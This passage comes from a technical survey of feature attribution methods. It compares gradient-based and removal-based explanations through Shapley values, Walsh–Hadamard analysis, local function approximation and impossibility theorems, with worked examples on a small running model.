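Mehrpanah and colleagues (2025) bring these methods closer to the probabilistic view by treating each as a way to create a smoother surrogate of the network. They group NoiseGrad with methods that use a perturbation distribution. Grad-CAM creates its surrogate from part of the network, and LRP and DeepLIFT modify the network's structure. But the paper's formula for many gradient methods is still the average gradient over altered inputs.

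Only the input varies in this formula, and the paper doesn't derive any of the four methods from it. It reports how grainy the heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT are, and doesn't test NoiseGrad. Those results don't show that the methods fit the formula, since one can measure the graininess of any picture. The tables list LRP as undefined for the SoftPlus network and the vision transformer.

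The scores may not even be the gradient of a surrogate. If they are the gradient of a smooth surrogate, the first score must change with x2 at the same rate as the second changes with x1. For the running model with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the scores 2x1 + 1.5x1x2 and 1.5x1x2. The two rates are 1.5x1 and 1.5x2, which differ unless x1 equals x2, so no smooth surrogate has these scores as its gradient at every input. Without the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline, both rates are 1.5, and the scores are the gradient of the surrogate 2x1 + 1.5x1x2.

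### Breadth and precision

The set-theoretic view covers many more methods than the probabilistic view, and Covert and colleagues call it "the broadest unifying theory yet". However, it doesn't contain every earlier framework. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 framework included LRP and DeepLIFT because it required only that an explanation be a sum of feature scores. The removal framework also requires a way to make predictions from part of the input, which excludes both methods.

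A framework can cover more methods if it requires less of them. For any heatmap, u(S) can be defined as the sum of the scores of the features in S. The Shapley values of this set function are the original scores, so in a trivial sense every attribution method has a set function. Covert and colleagues' definitions rule this out for a method such as Grad-CAM, because the values of removed features must not affect u(S) and the Grad-CAM score of a pixel in S can depend on pixels outside it. The probabilistic view has a similar loophole because its explainer is only "usually" a gradient or an approximation of one. If any calculation could be the explainer, LRP would also fit, with a distribution that puts all the probability on the original input.

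The requirements that exclude some methods also make the fit informative for the rest. For SmoothGrad, the noise distribution determines exactly how much of each wave remains. With σ = 0.01, 82% of the ripple's slope remains, so the first score must be 5 + 0.82 × 6.3, or about 10.2. Occlusion and RISE are on the same list, but no such calculation applies to them. They don't fit the 2025 formula either, because they use no gradients.

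Precision also varies within the set-theoretic view, where the three choices fully determine occlusion's scores but not which features L2X selects.

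## Can one view be translated into the other?

One view can be partly translated into the other. We can rewrite many scores that come from a set function as averages over randomly masked inputs, which is close to the probabilistic form. Translating from the probabilistic form to set functions is harder, because a gradient depends on inputs that the set function does not cover. But gradients and Fourier analysis both have counterparts for set functions.

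### Scores as averages over random masks

Many summaries are linear in u, which means that each score adds up the values u(S) after multiplying them by fixed numbers:

a_i = Σ_S c_i(S) · u(S)

The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value, and removing or adding one feature all have this form. If we draw S at random and every subset has some chance p(S) of coming up, we can divide each number by that chance and turn the sum into an average:

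a_i = E[w_i(S) · u(S)], where w_i(S) = c_i(S) / p(S)

With a fixed baseline, u(S) is the model's output on a masked copy of the input, so this is an average over perturbed inputs. In the running model, f(x1, x2) = 2x1 + 3x1x2 at (1, 1), the outputs are 0 with neither feature, 2 with x1, 0 with x2 and 5 with both. If the four masks are equally likely, the Shapley weight is +2 for a mask that keeps the feature and −2 for one that removes it:

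x1: (−2·0 + 2·2 − 2·0 + 2·5) / 4 = 3.5

x2: (−2·0 − 2·2 + 2·0 + 2·5) / 4 = 1.5

With more features, the Shapley weights become very uneven. For 20 features and equally likely masks, the mask that keeps only feature i has a weight of 2^20/20, or about 52,000, and comes up about once in a million draws. A sample of a few thousand masks would almost certainly not include it. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) instead gives every subset size the same probability. The weights are then (d+1)/|S| for masks that keep the feature and −(d+1)/(d−|S|) for masks that remove it, so with 20 features none exceeds 21 in magnitude.

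SmoothGrad has the same form. Cai and Wunder's estimate of it, E[f(x + ε) · ε_i]/σ², is an average of outputs with weights ε_i/σ². If a coin flip replaces the Gaussian noise, so that ε_i is +1/2 when the mask keeps feature i and −1/2 when it removes it, then the variance σ² is 1/4, the weights are +2 and −2, and the formula gives the Banzhaf value. SmoothGrad and the Banzhaf value therefore both measure how strongly the output varies with a feature's perturbation, but they use different perturbations.

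In this translation, the explainer is an output multiplied by an arbitrary weight, whereas Mehrpanah and colleagues mean a gradient or something close to one. Because the translated form fits every linear summary, it gives little information about any particular one. It still doesn't cover subset selection, LOCO or SAGE.

### What RISE has in common with the Banzhaf value

Covert and colleagues call RISE and the Banzhaf value ψ_i closely related, and with an inclusion probability of 1/2 we can state the relation exactly. LIME with equal weights, which computes the Banzhaf value, gives twice the difference between the RISE score and the mean of u. The RISE score is therefore:

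E[u(S) | i ∈ S] = E[u(S)] + ψ_i / 2

For the running model, this gives 1.75 + 1.75 = 3.5 and 1.75 + 0.75 = 2.5. The mean is the same for every feature, so RISE and the Banzhaf value always produce the same ranking.

If RISE keeps features with a probability other than 0.5, its ranking can differ from the Banzhaf ranking. For the model 0.3x1 + x2x3 at (1, 1, 1), with removed features set to zero, the Banzhaf values are 0.3 for x1 and 0.5 for each of the others. But if each feature is kept with probability 0.2, adding x2 raises the output by only 0.2 on average, because x3 is usually missing. The same holds for x3, while x1 still adds 0.3, so RISE ranks x1 first.

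### The gradient of a set function

A set function has no gradient, because each feature is either in or out. In 1972 the game theorist Guillermo Owen filled in the values between these extremes by letting each feature be in with some probability. His multilinear extension is the average of u when each feature i is included independently with probability t_i:

U(t1, …, td) = Σ_S u(S) · Π_{i∈S} t_i · Π_{i∉S} (1 − t_i)

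For the running model, only the subsets {1} and {1, 2} have non-zero values, so:

U(t1, t2) = 2·t1(1 − t2) + 5·t1t2 = 2t1 + 3t1t2

To find the slope for feature i, let S be a random subset of the other features. With probability t_i the feature joins S, and otherwise it stays out:

U = t_i · E[u(S ∪ {i})] + (1 − t_i) · E[u(S)]

∂U/∂t_i = E[u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)]

The slope is therefore an expected marginal contribution. The point at which we take it determines which subsets count most, and several familiar summaries turn out to be the same gradient at different points:

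| Where the gradient is taken | Summary | Running model | x1x2x3 at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities 0 | Add one feature | (2, 0) | 0 each |
| All probabilities 1/2 | Banzhaf value | (3.5, 1.5) | 1/4 each |
| All probabilities 1 | Remove one feature | (5, 3) | 1 each |
| Average along the diagonal from 0 to 1 | Shapley value | (3.5, 1.5) | 1/3 each |

To derive the last row, give every feature the same probability t. The other features then form a particular subset S with probability t^|S| · (1 − t)^(d−1−|S|). Averaging this over t from 0 to 1 gives:

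∫ t^|S| (1 − t)^(d−1−|S|) dt = |S|! (d − 1 − |S|)! / d! = 1 / (d · C(d−1, |S|))

That is exactly the weight of S in Shapley's formula, so:

φ_i = ∫ ∂U/∂t_i (t, …, t) dt

The same result follows if we imagine that each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. If feature i arrives at time t, each other feature has already arrived with probability t. All orders of arrival are equally likely, so averaging i's marginal contribution over its arrival time is the same as averaging it over all orders.

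### Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

The diagonal formula is Integrated Gradients applied to U, with an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros. The usual Integrated Gradients is applied to the model f itself. For a photograph with a black baseline, the usual method evaluates f at the halfway point on the picture at half brightness, whereas U at its halfway point is the average of f's output over pictures in which a random half of the pixels are black and the rest are untouched.

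This difference has no effect if the model is multilinear, with no feature raised to a power above one. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so dimming every feature gives the same output as averaging over the masks. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with the same baseline therefore agree on the running model at every input. At (2, 1), for example, both give (7, 3).

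Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree when the model raises a variable to a power. At (1, 1), the model x1²x2 has the same set function as x1x2, so U = t1t2 and the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2). Integrated Gradients gives (2/3, 1/3) because it integrates the model's own gradient, which is (2α², α²) at the point (α, α).

The same thing happens in neural networks, even without powers. The single unit ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 2) has the same four outputs, so its Shapley values are also (1/2, 1/2). Along the path, the unit outputs zero until α reaches 2/3. Over the last third its gradient is (2, 1), so Integrated Gradients gives (2/3, 1/3).

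The extra credit for x1 can depend on how the data were recorded. Suppose x1 is the side of a square field and x2 is the yield per unit of area, so that x1²x2 is the total harvest. If the dataset recorded the field's area instead of its side, the model would be a plain product and Integrated Gradients would give (1/2, 1/2). The Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2) either way because it uses only the baseline and actual values of each feature, but for the same reason it doesn't reflect anything the model does between those values.

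A set function can reproduce the Integrated Gradients scores if we cut the features into pieces. Divide each feature in x1²x2 into N equal parts, treat each part as a separate player, and add up the Shapley values of the parts. The total for x1 is:

2/3 − 1/(6N)

The score is 1/2 with one part per feature, about 0.58 with two, and 0.65 with ten. As N grows, it approaches the Integrated Gradients score of 2/3, a limit economists call the Aumann–Shapley value. But u then assigns values to parts of features, and its value for "the first tenth of x1" is no longer a prediction with whole features missing.

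The plain gradient is also a limit of Shapley values, if the baseline moves with the input. For the running model at (1, 1) with baseline (1 − h, 1 − h), the Shapley values divided by h are (5 − 1.5h, 3 − 1.5h). These are the usual Shapley values when h = 1, and they approach the gradient, (5, 3), as h shrinks to zero. But a baseline that is always just below the input violates the invariance condition, because it reveals the values it is supposed to hide. The gradient is therefore outside the removal framework, even though it is a limit of Shapley values.

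### Waves over subsets

Fourier analysis works on set functions too, with waves that take only the values +1 and −1. Let z_i be +1 if feature i stays in and −1 if it is removed. For each group of features T, the product of their z's is a wave that changes sign whenever one feature in T enters or leaves. Every set function is a sum of such waves:

u(S) = Σ_T c_T · Π_{i∈T} z_i

Each coefficient c_T is the average of u multiplied by that wave, over all subsets. This is the Walsh–Hadamard transform. For the running model it gives:

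u = 1.75 + 1.75z1 + 0.75z2 + 0.75z1z2

With x1 alone, for instance, this is 1.75 + 1.75 − 0.75 − 0.75 = 2. The coefficient of z1z2 is 0.75, while the interaction found earlier was 3, because the model's term 3x1x2 written in waves is 0.75(1 + z1)(1 + z2), which adds 0.75 to all four coefficients.

The RISE score of a feature is the constant plus the feature's own coefficient, and its Banzhaf value is twice that coefficient. The Shapley value also uses larger groups, but only those with an odd number of features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, list the conversion, which in the notation used here is:

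φ_i = 2 · Σ c_T / |T|, over groups T that contain i and have an odd size

(They define the waves with the opposite sign, so their version begins with −2.) The running model has only two features, so it has no odd-sized group larger than one, and its Shapley and Banzhaf values are therefore the same. For x1x2x3 at (1, 1, 1), all eight coefficients are 1/8. The Banzhaf value is 2/8 = 1/4, and the Shapley value is 2 · (1/8 + 1/24) = 1/3.

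Even-sized groups don't contribute to the Shapley value because every order of adding the features has a reverse. If feature i joins the set S in one order, in the reverse order it joins all the features that came after it. The wave for an even-sized group has the same value for a subset and its complement, so the two marginal contributions are opposite and cancel. SmoothGrad loses information in a similar way, since symmetric noise cancels the part of a model that responds in the same way to an increase and a decrease in the input.

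This cancellation explains why it helps to run the model on the complement of every sampled mask, which practitioners had found useful without knowing why. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues prove that, under symmetric weights, this pairing splits the regression behind KernelSHAP into separate odd and even parts, and only the odd part affects the scores. Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits only the odd part. It uses a quick tree-based model to pick out the odd-sized groups likely to matter, then estimates their coefficients by regression. On eight prediction tasks, with about 100 model runs per feature, it had the best average rank of eleven estimators.

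### How random masking damps interactions

Suppose we keep each feature with probability λ and average the model's output over the masks. An interaction among several features contributes only when the mask keeps all of them. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proves that this averaging multiplies each interaction m(T) by λ^|T|. With λ = 1/2, the running model's main effect falls from 2 to 1 and its interaction from 3 to 0.75. An interaction among ten features would shrink to less than a thousandth of its size.

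The Walsh coefficients behave less neatly, because masking also moves weight from larger groups to smaller ones. The operation that shrinks each wave by its own factor is random flipping, which can restore a missing feature as well as remove a present one. If each feature flips with probability 1/4, a wave over k features shrinks by a factor of (1/2)^k. The table compares the two for the running model:

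| Wave | Original coefficient | After masking, λ = 1/2 | After flipping, probability 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.75 | 0.69 | 1.75 |
| z1 | 1.75 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| z2 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| z1z2 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Flipping is closer than masking to SmoothGrad's Gaussian noise, because both multiply each wave by its own factor. Flipping and masking both favour small groups, so masks like those of RISE act as a low-pass filter over subsets, but they don't reliably damp fast waves over a pixel's value.

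Jin and colleagues use this result to study whether an explanation is stable. They start with the features a method selected as important, add up to r others at random, and measure how often the prediction stays the same. About 150 random additions are enough to estimate this rate to within 0.1 with 90% confidence, however many features the input has. They also prove that averaging the model over masks can raise a guaranteed minimum for the rate by multiplying its distance from 1 by λ. With λ = 1/2, a minimum of 0.6 would become 0.8. The new guarantee applies to the averaged model, not the original.

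In experiments on image and text classifiers, keeping at least half the features generally made predictions more stable but slightly less accurate. On images, the features that LIME and SHAP selected were more stable than those selected by gradient-based methods. The test masks features, as LIME and SHAP do, so this result is not neutral evidence in their favor.

### Two meanings of frequency

Both views therefore allow spectral analysis, but "frequency" means something different in each. Over subsets, a high frequency means that many features act together, whereas over pixel values it means that the output oscillates quickly as a pixel changes. The ripple 0.1 sin(20πx1) has a high frequency over pixel values, but it doesn't change u, so the running model's Walsh coefficients stay the same. By contrast, the product of ten features is linear in each feature, yet at an input of all ones most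 of its Walsh coefficients belong to groups of five or more features.

The two meanings can also coincide. One example is the slow wave in the total brightness of 10,000 pixels, which SmoothGrad almost entirely removes. If every pixel is white and removing a pixel turns it black, the wave's squared Walsh coefficients are concentrated on groups of about 955 pixels, so random flipping removes the wave too.

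### Finding the important groups in a large model

A text with 1,000 words has 2^1000 Walsh coefficients, but if only a few are large, it may be possible to find them without calculating the rest. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models by masking words or sentences in patterns taken from error-correcting codes.

We can show the principle with the running model. Suppose we run it first with neither feature and then with both, which gives 0 and 5. Half the difference is 2.5, the sum of the coefficients of z1 and z2. If only one of them were non-zero, we would know its size but not which one it was. To find out, we run the model on the shifted masks {1} and {2}, which give 2 and 0. Half of that difference is 1, the coefficient of z1 minus that of z2. If only z1 mattered, the two half-differences would be equal, and if only z2 mattered, they would have opposite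 signs. In SPEX, a longer series of shifts gives each group of features its own pattern of signs, and a decoding algorithm identifies the group from the pattern even when smaller coefficients add some noise.

Scoring each feature separately can hide the joint effects that such groups show. Kang and colleagues found that, in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods with one score per word credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment, while SPEX identifies the double negative as a pair. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, SPEX's most important group of three matched the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

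SPEX can fail if many coefficients are large, and it often needs tens of thousands of model runs. Butler and colleagues noticed that important groups of features tend to contain smaller important groups, and they used this pattern in ProxySPEX to reduce the number of runs about tenfold. When they dropped one feature from a group with a large coefficient, the smaller group also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time. Decision trees learn such nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX trains a collection of trees to imitate the language model and calculates the coefficients from the trees. In a simulation where the important groups were not nested, the trees did worse.

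The same approach works for things that are either present or absent, with no values in between. Butler and colleagues also applied it to training images and to attention heads, which are components of a language model. When the features are attention heads, masking one means setting its output to zero. Waves over pixel values have no obvious equivalent for attention heads.

How far large groups can be ignored depends on the model and the purpose. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the groups that SPEX found usually had fewer than five features. But Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues tested a Shapley estimator that treats all interactions among five or more features as zero, and it did well on most tree-based models and poorly on neural networks. For film reviews classified by a neural network, the estimator's mean squared error was about 35 times that of OddSHAP. Both results can be right,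 because a few small groups may reproduce most of the variation in a network's output while many weaker interactions among larger groups, if ignored, still add up to a noticeable error in the Shapley values.

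## Which broader frameworks cover both families, and do they say which method to trust?

Several frameworks describe gradient methods and removal methods with a single formula, without translating one kind into the other. They help explain why methods disagree, but it is less clear whether they help anyone choose a method, because some impossibility results apply to both families.

### Fitting a simple model near the input

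Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat an explanation as a simple model g that imitates the original model f around the input x. They call this local function approximation. One draws altered copies of x and picks the g that matches f best on them:

g* = the g that minimises E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)]

Here ξ is random noise that we add to x or multiply x by, and the loss ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g. For all eight methods in the framework, g is linear and its coefficients w are the feature scores. The methods differ only in the loss and in the noise, which defines the neighbourhood.

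SmoothGrad uses Gaussian noise and a loss that compares slopes instead of outputs:

ℓ = ‖∇f(x + ξ) − w‖²

The w that minimizes the average squared distance to a set of gradients is their mean, so the best w is the SmoothGrad attribution, E[∇f(x + ξ)]. It becomes the plain gradient as the noise ξ shrinks to zero.

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros multiplies the features by noise. Draw one number ξ between 0 and 1 and go to the point ξx, which lies on the line from the baseline to the input. If we now increase the multiplier of feature i alone, the feature moves by x_i times as much, so the output changes at the rate x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. The loss compares these rates with w, and the best w is again their mean:

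w_i = x_i · E[∂f(ξx)/∂x_i]

For the running model, f(x1, x2) = 2x1 + 3x1x2 at (1, 1), this gives (3.5, 1.5), as before. If ξ stays close to 1, the result is Input×Gradient.

LIME and KernelSHAP fit easily because they were already defined as linear fits to the outputs on masked copies. Occlusion fits less well. Han and colleagues require that the loss be zero only when g matches f on every copy, but for occlusion they make g match the drop in output when a feature is removed. In the running model, this gives w = (5, 3) and a loss of zero, even though g is 5 and f is 2 when only x1 is present.

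### SmoothGrad and a continuous version of LIME

The eighth method in the framework is C-LIME, from *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021). It adds Gaussian noise to copies of the input and fits an ordinary linear regression to the model's outputs. Unlike LIME's default software, it doesn't bin features, weight samples by distance, or add a penalty to the regression. Agarwal and colleagues proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same scores on average if they use the same noise.

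With one feature, the regression slope is the covariance of the noise and the output, divided by the variance of the noise:

slope = E[ε · f(x + ε)] / σ²

Stein's lemma turns this into an average gradient. The density p of Gaussian noise satisfies p′(ε) = −ε p(ε)/σ², so integration by parts gives:

E[f′(x + ε)] = ∫ f′(x + ε) p(ε) dε = −∫ f(x + ε) p′(ε) dε = E[ε · f(x + ε)] / σ²

The left-hand side is SmoothGrad and the right-hand side is C-LIME. With several features, the covariance matrix of the noise replaces σ². Cai and Wunder estimate the gradient from outputs alone with the same formula as C-LIME, so C-LIME also gives (5, 3) for the running model.

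The paper states the theorem for any function, but integration by parts fails if the output jumps. A decision tree is flat between its jumps, so SmoothGrad gives zero almost everywhere. C-LIME still detects a jump. With σ = 0.5, it gives a slope of about 0.8 for a model that steps from 0 to 1 exactly at the input.

The two methods also differ when there are few copies. With 50 copies and σ = 0.1, the typical error in x1's score for the running model is about 0.04 for SmoothGrad and 0.07 for C-LIME. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found in experiments that SmoothGrad converged faster.

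They also derive a limit on how fast both methods' scores can change as the input moves. If no gradient is larger than M, the limit is M/(2σ) per unit of distance. This is too small, because for the model |x|, where M = 1, the rate reaches 0.8/σ near zero. A limit of 0.8M/σ does hold. Like theirs, it doesn't depend on the number of features d, whereas the limits for removal methods grow with √d.

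C-LIME never removes a feature, so the theorem connects gradients with regression but not with feature removal. Ordinary LIME does remove features and can give quite different scores.

### Sharing out the terms of a Taylor series

A Taylor series around the baseline writes the model as a sum of terms, each a product of powers of the features' distances from their baseline values. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* groups the terms by the features they contain. Terms with only one feature make up that feature's independent effect, and terms with several features are interactions. The paper proves that the terms for a group of features add up to the group's Harsanyi dividend, the quantity m(S) from game theory. In the running model, the dividend is 2 for x1 and 3 for the pair.

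A method's scores then depend on how it divides the terms among the features. Single-feature occlusion gives each term in full to every feature in it, and the Shapley value splits each term equally among its features. Integrated Gradients splits each term in proportion to the features' powers, which is why it gave (2/3, 1/3) for x1²x2 where the Shapley value gave (1/2, 1/2).

The list includes Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT, which neither of the two main views covers, but some entries need qualification. The paper describes Input×Gradient as giving each feature only its first-order term. In the running model, that term is 2 for x1 and 0 for x2, but Input×Gradient gives (5, 3). The paper's formula for Input×Gradient takes the derivative at the input, while the series takes derivatives at the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, Input×Gradient does fit the general scheme if each feature receives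 every term multiplied by that feature's power in the term.

DeepLIFT's standard rule has the same entry as Integrated Gradients, but the entry can only describe how credit moves back through one layer. It can't hold for a whole network, because DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function and so have the same Taylor series. For Grad-CAM, the paper treats activations inside the network as the inputs. ReLU networks have no Taylor series at their kinks, so the paper substitutes a smooth approximation.

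The paper also proposes three principles for fair sharing. A feature should get all of its independent effect, an interaction should go only to the features that take part in it, and the shares should add up to the whole interaction. Occlusion violates the last principle in the running model because it counts the interaction of 3 twice. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients satisfy all three principles, so they are no basis for choosing between an equal split and one based on powers, even though the two can rank features differently.

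### Building up from rectangles

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, start with a model so simple that its explanation seems obvious. It outputs 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside. With two features between 0 and 1, let the rectangle cover a < x1 ≤ b and c < x2 ≤ d. One possible rule gives x1 a score of d − c if x1 lies between a and b, and 0 otherwise. The rule for x2 is the same with the roles swapped. If the rectangle spans nearly the whole range of x2, almost any value of x2 falls within it, so x1 gets most of the credit.

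A fine enough grid of rectangles approximates any continuous model. Adding up their scores and letting the grid shrink gives:

a_1 = ∫ f(x1, y) dy

This is the model's average output when x1 keeps its value and the other feature varies evenly over its range, which statisticians call partial dependence. For the running model at (1, 1), the scores are (3.5, 2.5), the same as those of RISE with an inclusion probability of 1/2. They agree because the model is linear in each feature separately, so the average over all values between 0 and 1 equals the average over the two endpoints.

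Other rules for rectangles give other methods. This extends to any method that meets two conditions. Its score for the sum of two models must be the sum of its scores for each, and tiny changes to a model's outputs must produce only tiny changes in the scores. A theorem from functional analysis shows that each score is then an integral of the model's outputs, with positive weights on some inputs and negative weights on others, like the Shapley value's weights on masked inputs.

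This condition divides methods differently from the two main views. SmoothGrad satisfies it as long as its noisy copies of the input stay within the allowed range, because Stein's lemma rewrites the average gradient as a weighted average of outputs. The plain gradient fails because a small ripple can greatly change a slope. Integrated Gradients also fails when there are two or more features. For example, adding 0.1 sin(20π(x1 − x2)) to the running model never changes the output by more than 0.1, and this ripple is zero along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). But its slopes on that path are 6.3 and −6.3, so the Integrated Gradients scores change from (3.5, 1.5) to (9.8, −4.8). The Shapley values with a baseline of zeros don't change.

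Taimeskhanov and Garreau present their approach as an alternative to axioms, which they consider too restrictive. They prove that any linear and complete method that gives unused features a score of zero must equal a gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus the attribution of the remaining curvature. All such methods therefore agree on nearly linear models. But without these requirements, a method can give a non-zero score to a feature that the model ignores, as partial dependence and RISE can.

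### How the frameworks compare

| Framework | Gradient methods | Removal methods | Methods inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Plain gradient, Input×Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP | None |
| *Taylor Interactions* | Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients | Occlusion, Shapley value | Grad-CAM, LRP, DeepLIFT |
| Taimeskhanov and Garreau | SmoothGrad | Occlusion, RISE, Shapley value, LIME without a penalty | None |

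The last row follows from the continuity condition and isn't a list given in the paper. None of the three frameworks covers as many removal methods as Covert and colleagues do, and none includes methods that explain a model's loss over a dataset.

Local function approximation gives each explanation a measurable error, but it doesn't show how an interaction is split. The Taylor series shows which part of a model two methods divide differently, but it doesn't cover SmoothGrad. So neither framework replaces the game theory or the Fourier analysis of the two main views.

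In a July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey classify attribution methods by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what baseline the input is compared with, which path connects the input to that baseline, which perturbations count as local, and what quantity a network passes backward. They argue that no method is free of assumptions and offer a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions along with the heatmap.

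Zhang and colleagues group methods by whether they use perturbation, gradients or linear approximation. They find the same techniques in methods that score training examples or parts of a network instead of features. For instance, leave-one-out retraining is occlusion applied to training examples. Datamodels fits a linear model to random subsets of the training data, much as LIME does to random subsets of features. The categories overlap, since LIME perturbs its input as well as fitting a linear model. For feature attribution, Zhang and colleagues use local function approximation as the common framework.

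### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any simple model in the class G can achieve in approximating f. However well an explanation from G fits f in one neighbourhood of x, the input being explained, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d(f, G). To prove this, they choose a neighbourhood that stretches from x to the input where the explanation's error is largest. That error is at least d(f, G) because no model in G has a smaller worst-case error.

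The running model shows the trade-off when both features lie between 0 and 1. The plain gradient at (1, 1) gives the linear model −3 + 5x1 + 3x2, which is exact at that input but wrong by 3 at (0, 0). LIME with equal weights gives −0.75 + 3.5x1 + 1.5x2, which is wrong by 0.75 at (1, 1) but never by more than that anywhere in the range. No linear model has a smaller maximum error. Someone interested in small changes from the input should prefer the gradient, while LIME is the better choice for a rough guide to the whole range.

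Given the theorem, asking for the best explanation makes no sense until someone specifies a neighbourhood. An additional criterion, called model recovery, narrows the choice by requiring a method to return f's coefficients when f is itself linear. For continuous features, this favours the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient meet the criterion only without the final multiplication by the input. For features that are either present or absent, the criterion favours LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion.

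But the model recovery criterion assumes that the user wants coefficients. In the earlier investment example, the coefficients show where to put the next dollar, while the coefficients multiplied by the inputs show where the existing capital came from. The criterion favors methods that answer the first question, but it doesn't show that the second question is worse.

Their experiments support this. For 100 country-year records in a life expectancy dataset, they perturbed the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much a neural network's output changed. When they set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient did best. When they added small Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Which methods did best therefore depended largely on the type of perturbation. The two groups also don't match the division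 between gradient and removal methods, because Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient are gradient methods but did best in the same test as LIME.

### What SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot reveal

The no-free-lunch theorem shows only that an explanation must fail somewhere. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that some methods can fail in the neighbourhood the user asks about. They consider a user who wants to know what happens when one feature changes slightly. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would improve the chance of approval, or a hospital may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. The user sees only the attribution scores and must decide between two possible behaviours, such as the model's output rising or falling.

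The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. If the baseline is a distribution, completeness means the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. Linearity, in this paper, means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score is the score its own function would get alone. SHAP with marginal averaging has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients for sufficiently smooth models.

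The baseline must also put some weight outside the range the user asks about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviours in question with linear pieces elsewhere, as ReLU neural networks can.

Three models with a single feature are enough to show the problem. The input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the user asks what happens between 0.9 and 1.1:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score |
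|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | −2 |

Straight lines connect the points. Completeness requires the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. A and B therefore get the same score, although increasing the feature raises one output and lowers the other. A and C behave identically near the input but get scores with opposite signs. With more features, linearity allows the same construction for each feature.

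Suppose the user answers "falling" with probability p on seeing a score of 1. The answer is then right with probability 1 − p for A and p for B. These add up to 1 whatever p is, and a user who ignored the score and tossed a coin would do equally well. The theorem generalises this to any pair of behaviours:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance of a right answer on the hardest model with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second.

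SHAP fits the set-theoretic framework and Integrated Gradients fits the probabilistic one, so belonging to either framework doesn't make a method useful for this question. The fairness principles based on Taylor terms don't help, since they endorse these same two methods. Completeness isn't the only source of the problem. Occlusion isn't complete in general, but with one feature it also compares the outputs at 1 and 0, so it too gives A and B the same score.

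SmoothGrad isn't complete, but a similar counterexample applies to it. With σ = 0.1, about 32% of the noisy copies fall more than 0.1 from the input. A model with slope 1 within that distance and about −2.15 beyond it gets a SmoothGrad score of zero, as does the same model with both slopes reversed in sign. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional averaging but haven't proved one.

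SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem is about what their scores fail to reveal. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise it as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### Worst cases and typical cases

The theorem concerns the hardest models, and networks trained on real data might be easier. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. The first is a calculation for simple models of the form ax^n − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If n = 2, the input is 1, and the baseline is equally likely to be 0.87 or −0.87, then the slope at the input is 2a − 1, but any complete method gives a score of 0.25a − 1. The signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens for 31% of models.

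The second is an experiment on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks trained on each. The researchers moved single features by up to 10% of their range and tested whether the scores could be used to predict if the output would rise, and if it was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to chance on images. The version of LIME tested here samples points from a Gaussian around the input, which makes it close to C-LIME, so its resemblance to SmoothGrad is expected.

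Researchers do make the mistake the theorem describes. In a 2021 study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival. But in the model x − x², the feature x has a Shapley value of zero at x = 1 with baseline 0, even though the model's slope there is −1.

### Choosing a method for a particular question

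One could reply that nobody needs a method that works for every purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues largely agree, and they recommend stating the task first and then looking for a method that solves it. A removal score reliably measures the change it is defined to measure. In the running example, the model's output falls by 3 when x2 goes from 1 to 0, and unusual behaviour at other inputs can't make that figure wrong.

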